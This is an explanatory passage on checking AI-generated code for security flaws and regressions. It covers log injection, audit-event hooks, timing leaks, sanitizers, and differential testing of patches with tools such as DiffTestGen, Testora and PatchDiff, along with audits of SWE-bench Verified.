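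Generating more programs makes it more likely that at least one is secure. In every model family that Santos de Moura and colleagues tested, the gap was smaller when they asked whether at least one of 50 programs both worked and was secure. But comparing outputs can't identify a secure program that gives the same outputs as the insecure ones.

### Flaws that all the candidates share

For some weaknesses, almost no program in the pool is safe. Nearly all the working programs from every model family allowed log injection, for example. The Python programs typically write a line such as `f"[{timestamp}] Received: {msg}"` to a log, so an attacker can put a line break in the message and forge a second entry with the text after it. Web response splitting, which exploits line breaks in the same way, was nearly as common, although GPT-5 avoided it in more than half of its working programs.

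Even a hostile message produces no disagreement if every candidate program writes the same two lines to the log. If 98% of a model's programs have the flaw, all five programs in a pool have it 90% of the time. Nearly all the other pools contain exactly one safe program, and a vote on the contents of the log would discard that program because its log differs from the other four.

As with any other shared failure, evidence from outside the pool helps. Checking that each message adds exactly one line to the log finds the flaw in a program without comparing it to another.

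### Recording side effects

One can also extend the comparison from a program's outputs to its effects, meaning the files it opens or deletes, the processes it starts and the connections it attempts. Python reports many such actions as *audit events*, and a few lines collect them:

```python
import sys

def effects(program, text):
    events = []
    sys.addaudithook(lambda event, args: events.append(event))
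    try:
        program(text)
    except Exception:
        pass
    return set(events)
```

A hook stays active until the process ends, so each call needs a fresh process. On the ordinary input `[(1, 4), (2, 6)]`, `exec` is in the set for E but not in the set for A. Python reports `exec` when a program evaluates text as code. This difference appears on a valid input, so nobody had to design an attack to find it.

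Differences in effects still need to be judged, since a program may have a good reason to write a temporary file. Python also doesn't report everything, and C code can bypass the events, so the sandbox should contain a few decoy files to be checked after each run. If all the candidates call `eval`, their events will match, and only a rule that forbids the call will reveal the problem.

### Timing that gives away a secret

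One of the SusVibes solutions leaks information through its speed. The task was to write the password check for Django, a framework for building websites. Checking a password is deliberately slow, and Django's own version does the slow computation even if an account has no usable password. The version by SWE-agent and Claude 4 Sonnet skipped it and returned immediately. This version gave the right answer and passed the functional tests, but it rejected logins to these accounts faster than logins with usernames that didn't exist. An attacker could use the difference to find out which usernames are real.

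To check whether a program's resource use, such as its running time, leaks a secret, a tester runs the program on two inputs that differ only in that secret, whereas a speed test runs two programs on the same input. DifFuzz, which Nilizadeh, Noller and Păsăreanu published in 2019, automates the leak check with a fuzzer that searches for inputs on which changing the secret makes the largest difference in resource use.

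Small timing leaks are hard to measure. If two response times differ by 1 ms on average and individual times have a standard deviation of 20 ms, it takes about 6,300 measurements of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An attacker may be able to take that many measurements, so 30 runs without a visible difference don't show that a login page is safe. Counting instructions instead of measuring time removes most of the noise, but it misses differences that come from the processor's caches.

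### Sanitizers, static analysis and review

A C program can read past the end of an array and still print the right answer if the stray value doesn't affect the result. A compiler can add checks called *sanitizers* that run with the program. One of them stops the program at such a read, so the flaw shows up as a crash. On the CWEval tasks, some working programs from OpenAI's newest models read out of bounds, though none of GPT-4o's do.

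Sanitizers check only the code that an input reaches, so they depend on good inputs. They detect faults such as memory, arithmetic and threading errors, but do not flag a program for deleting a file. They also slow the program down, so speed tests should run without them.

*Static analysis* examines the source without running it. A rule that flags every call to `eval` finds E's flaw immediately, but the rules cover only patterns that somebody has written down. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite a test of code written by GitHub Copilot in which the analysis tool CodeQL found the weakness under study in 18% of samples and people found it in 74%. Static analysis also flags code that no attacker could exploit.

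Models do not reliably predict the security risks in a task. Zhao and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet choose the likely weaknesses from a list before it wrote each feature. It chose an average of 7.2 types per task, when only about one applied, and still missed at least a third of those that applied. Review by a security expert remains the best option for logs, logins and anything else that handles input from strangers, although experts are expensive and also miss things.

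### Asking for safer programs

It is often easier to prevent a flaw than to find one. Models tend to use whatever the prompt or the language provides. In one CWEval task, the prompt imports an unsafe loader for YAML, a common format for settings files, and most of the working Python programs used it. About one in five called the safe loader instead, and those were always secure. In another task, which involves checking a signed login token, Go programs got the check wrong 73% of the time and Python programs only 4%, because the Python library won't read a token unless the program names the signing method. For the interval task, adding "read the text with `ast.literal_eval`" to the prompt would probably have prevented E's flaw.

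General reminders have less effect. When Zhao and colleagues had the agent identify the risks first, the share of SusVibes tasks with a working and secure solution rose from 11.8% to 14.5%, a gain of five tasks, but the share with a working solution, secure or not, fell from 57.0% to 50.0%, a loss of thirteen. When they named the exact weakness, the two shares were 15.1% and 55.4%.

Differential testing can catch some of that damage. One can generate some candidates with security instructions and some without, then run them all on the same valid inputs. The added protection shouldn't change the results for valid inputs, so if a hardened program disagrees with the ordinary ones, the protection may have broken something.

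## Comparing changes to a large codebase

The interval task needs one function, which takes text and returns a list. Much real programming instead changes a system that already exists, and the rival candidates are then *patches*, sets of edits to the same code. Suppose that `merge` is part of a room-booking system and that the current version is program D. A user reports that when a short meeting lies inside a long one, the room shows as free too early. A model writes three patches:

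- P keeps the larger end, as A does.
- Q keeps the larger end and also changes `<=` to `<`, as in B.
- R keeps the larger end, but then saves the merged list in the database in place of the original meetings.

### Results outside the return value

P and R return the same list for every input, even though R destroys users' meetings, so the comparison has to cover stored data too. If the project keeps its data in SQLite, a database stored in a single file, this function lists the contents of every table:

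```python
def snapshot(db):
    names = db.execute(
        "select name from sqlite_master where type = 'table'").fetchall()
    return {name: sorted(map(repr, db.execute(f'select * from "{name}"')))
            for (name,) in names}
```

Every version starts from the same copy of the database and files, and the tester compares snapshots of both after each test. A stand-in for the outside service can log each network request, since a patch that sends every confirmation email twice may show the same page as one that sends it once. If a patch reorganises the database tables, the snapshots will differ even when nothing is wrong, so it is better to compare the results of the system's own queries.

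### The old version as a partial reference

The old version can run the same tests as the patches:

| Test | Old version | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested pair | `[(0, 2)]` | `[(0, 3)]` | `[(0, 3)]` | `[(0, 3)]` |
| Touching pair | `[(1, 5)]` | `[(1, 5)]` | `[(1, 3), (3, 5)]` | `[(1, 5)]` |
| Meetings stored after the nested pair | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The change on the nested pair is intended, because the user asked for it. Q's result on the touching pair is probably a *regression*, a change that breaks something that worked. The original one-sentence task didn't cover that case, but users of this system already get one block and nobody has asked for two. R's lost meeting is a regression too. A reworded log message would be a harmless difference.

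A patch that matched the old version on every test would leave the bug in place, so the old version is a guide only to behavior that should not change. *ADAPT* (2026), a system that generates tests for proposed changes, therefore looks for tests that fail on the old version and pass on the new one. It treats tests that pass on both as uninformative about the change. Those tests are still useful for comparing several patches, because if the old version and patch P pass a test that patch Q fails, Q may have broken something that worked before.

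*DPIAgent* (2026) ranks fail-then-pass tests by how many of three candidate patches make them pass. This is another form of voting, so a wrong test can rank first if all three patches are based on the same misreading.

The whole comparison then runs as follows:

1. Copy the old code once per patch, apply the patch, and build each copy in its own container.
2. Run the project's existing tests on every copy.
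3. List the functions that any of the patches edits, and find public functions that lead to them.
4. Generate tests that call those public functions and print the results, without stating what the results should be.
5. Run every test on the old version and on each patch, from the same starting data, and repeat the runs to remove flaky tests.
6. Group the tests that show the same difference, and classify each difference as intended, harmless or a regression.

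### DiffTestGen: finding a way to the changed code

The third step is often the obstacle, because patches tend to edit internal functions that users never call. In marshmallow, a Python library for converting and checking data, one change edited the internal function `_run_validator`, which a test should reach through a public function such as `validate`. Hu and colleagues designed DiffTestGen to find such routes. It takes a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes to a project, and works like this:

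1. It extracts the changed functions and sorts them into public functions, internal functions and special methods, such as the one Python runs when code calls an object like a function.
2. From each internal function, it follows the callers backwards until it reaches public functions. It keeps the shortest route from each public function, and at most five routes in all.
3. It gives a model the edits, the old and new code, and the import lines and documentation for the public functions, and asks for tests that expose a difference.
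4. It checks that each test is valid Python and calls no internal function, then runs it on both versions. The model gets up to five attempts to repair errors at each of these two stages.
5. It measures how many changed lines the tests reached. If some remain, it picks the earlier test that came closest to them, marks in the code which lines that test reached, and asks for more tests. It stops when coverage is complete or no longer rises.
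6. It runs each test again, discards any whose result varies, and reports differences in the output or in the type of error.

The coverage measure counts changed lines in both versions, because counting only the new lines would ignore what the deleted code did. If a patch deletes four lines and adds six, and the tests reach all four deleted lines in the old version but only three of the added lines in the new one, the coverage is 7/10.

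Hu and colleagues compared the tool with Testora, which Pradel (2025), in *Regression Testing with a Natural Language Oracle*, built earlier. Testora gives the model the edits and the names of the changed functions, but no routes to them. All versions used GPT-5 mini on 439 pull requests from four Python libraries:

| Method | Pull requests with a difference exposed | Changed lines reached | Tests generated |
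|---|---|---|---|
| Testora | 251 (57%) | 77.1% | 14,129 |
| Testora, asked for five times as many tests | 277 (63%) | 80.7% | 66,948 |
| Testora with coverage feedback | 261 (59%) | 80.7% | 14,988 |
| Testora with routes and documentation | 330 (75%) | 85.8% | 14,120 |
| DiffTestGen (both additions) | 350 (80%) | 92.7% | 15,055 |

Telling the model how to call the code helps far more than asking it for more tests. One pull request added a single line to Keras, a deep-learning library, and every test from both plain versions of Testora crashed trying to import a module that didn't exist.

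DiffTestGen found no difference in 89 of the pull requests. In 69 of these, neither plain version of Testora found one either. Most of those 69 were refactorings or changes to type annotations, so there may have been no difference to find. In the other 20, Testora did find a difference.

On a second set of 34 pull requests, DiffTestGen exposed differences in 28 with GPT-5 mini and in 21 with the older GPT-4o mini. The paper's headline figure, 78.2% of 463 pull requests, uses the lower of these results. (Ten pull requests are in both sets.)

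The changes are small, even though the projects are large. The tool skips any pull request that edits more than three source files, and the average pull request in the main set changed about 12 lines. The tool would also treat R like P unless a test happened to print the stored meetings.

### Intended, harmless or a regression

Most differences between an old and a new version are there on purpose. When Pradel labelled 164 differences by hand, only 25 were unintended. Testora's classifier gives a model the pull request's title, description and discussion, together with the test and both outputs, and asks five questions:

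- Is the difference noteworthy, or only a matter of wording or format?
- Is it likely to come from randomness?
- Does the test use only public functions?
- Are its inputs valid?
- Does the new output match what the developer meant to do?

Testora raises an alarm only if all five answers point to a real, unintended change. With GPT-4o mini, 58% of its alarms were right, and it caught 60% of the unintended differences. Across 164 differences, that means about 26 alarms, 15 of them right, and ten misses. Asking only whether the difference was intended caught 91% of the unintended differences, but only 24% of the alarms were right. Someone willing to read about three false alarms for each correct one in order to miss fewer regressions might prefer the single question. Current models would presumably do better at both.

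An unintended difference can also be an improvement. Of the 30 pull requests in which Testora found a real unintended change, 11 fixed a bug that their authors hadn't mentioned. One, meant to speed up grouping in the data-analysis library pandas, also stopped a crash on missing values. The other 19 contained regressions. In the scientific computing library SciPy, a change to the internal handling of arrays changed the entropy it calculated for the same data from 2.3588 to 2.5285. Pradel reported the 13 regressions that were still present, and the developers confirmed ten.

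Hu and colleagues applied the same classifier to the 70 pull requests where only DiffTestGen had exposed a difference. The classifier flagged seven, five of which were real regressions.

### Accepted patches that behave differently

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 reported issues from 12 Python projects. It accepts a patch that passes the test files the developers changed when they fixed the issue. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) checked 877 accepted patches from three coding tools.

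They first ran each project's full test suite, and 68 of the patches (7.8%) failed at least one test that the developers' own patch passed. They then used a tool called PatchDiff to generate tests that pass on one of the two patches and fail on the other. PatchDiff traces the existing tests to find which functions lead to the edited code, and shows the model how those tests call them. This matters because general-purpose test generators often could not get a project running. One such generator, CoverUp, was run on 133 of the patches and produced tests for only 40, partly because it could not set up requirements such as Django's database. None of its tests exposed a difference between patches, while PatchDiff's tests did for 56 patches.

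Across all 877 patches, PatchDiff found 260 (29.6%) that behaved differently from the developers' patch. The researchers inspected 77 of these:

| Verdict | Patches |
|---|---|
| Wrong | 22 (28.6%) |
| Right | 4 (5.2%) |
| Impossible to decide | 51 (66.2%) |

Half of the 22 wrong patches had passed all of the project's own tests. In SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, points with ordinary coordinates raised an error about imaginary numbers when automatic evaluation was off. The generated patch skipped the check in that mode, so the error disappeared, but SymPy then accepted points whose coordinates were imaginary.

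In the undecided cases, the correct choice usually depended on a detail the issue did not mention. For example, two patches for the plotting library Matplotlib both let users save a figure, but only the developers' patch kept the figure's canvas available when the figure was reloaded.

Wang and colleagues estimate from the sample that 11% of all accepted patches were wrong, but this counts every undecided patch as correct. Among patches that behaved differently, the share that were wrong could be from 29% to 95%, depending on how many of the undecided ones were wrong. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) recommends reporting unresolved cases alongside the wrong patches caught, the correct patches kept and the resources used for checking.

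The benchmark's scores are now mainly of historical interest. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently, which found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. Some tests required a function name that the issue never mentioned, so they rejected working patches. The models that OpenAI probed could also reproduce some of the developers' patches or task descriptions from memory. If a model has memorized the official patch, a match between its patch and the official one is not independent evidence that either is correct. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

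A newer collection, *SWEPatchTest* (2026), contains 27,749 correct and 54,830 incorrect patches written by models as recent as GPT-6 Astra. It is meant for measuring how well tests distinguish correct patches from incorrect ones.

### Model-written tests after the code changes

The procedure above uses tests that print results, because the results a model expects may belong to a different version of the program. Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*, measured this with eight models. For each model, they selected small Java and Python programs that passed all of that model's tests. They then edited each program and had the model write new tests from the edited code alone.

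After one-line edits that changed a program's behaviour, an average of 66.5% of the new tests passed. Of the 23,977 tests that failed, 99% passed on the original program. In one case, an edit made a program ignore its last input. GPT-5.2 wrote a test that supplied ten different strings and expected a count of 10, but the edited program returned 9.

Haroon and colleagues conclude that the models rely on patterns from training instead of reading the code. But a model could infer the program's purpose from the rest of the code and treat the edit as a bug. If the edit really is a bug, a test should fail on it.

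Edits that left the behaviour unchanged, such as renaming variables, also lowered the pass rate, to 79%. Part of this drop probably comes from keeping only programs whose first set of tests all passed. A second set for the same unedited program would probably have contained some failures too.

After a change in behaviour, only 29% of the new tests ran the same lines as an earlier test, and after a harmless edit, only 18% did. A comparison of patches should therefore use a single set of generated tests, run on every version. If each patch gets its own tests, differences between the tests will look like differences between the patches.

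### Which cost rises most

Set-up is the biggest initial obstacle. Pradel left out projects that he could not build reliably, so the published running times do not reflect how much work a difficult project takes to set up. Once a project builds, most of its set-up can be reused for later patches.

Run time grows from seconds to minutes. Each pull request took DiffTestGen about 16 minutes and cost about 4 cents in model fees. Testora took 12 minutes in Pradel's own experiment. Most of that time went to running tests, and a large part of the test time was spent compiling the project. Using more machines or building the old version in advance can shorten this.

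The effort of judging the differences probably rises most, because people have to do it again for every patch. When DiffTestGen exposed a difference, an average of 12 tests did so, and many of them showed the same difference. Even with the developers' patch for comparison, Wang and colleagues could not decide two-thirds of their cases.

Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*. They generated tests that pass on the old code and fail on a proposed change, and used automatic filters to cut human review by about 70%. They then asked 41 engineers whether the change in behaviour was intended. Eight of the cases were real bugs, four of them severe, and dismissing a false alarm took only a few minutes.

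Those engineers, however, could say what their changes were for, while there may be nobody who knows the purpose of a patch written by an agent. One remedy is to have the agent list the behaviour it means to change, and to treat every other difference as suspect. The person who reported the issue should approve the list before anyone relies on it, since an agent that misread the issue will list the wrong changes as intended.
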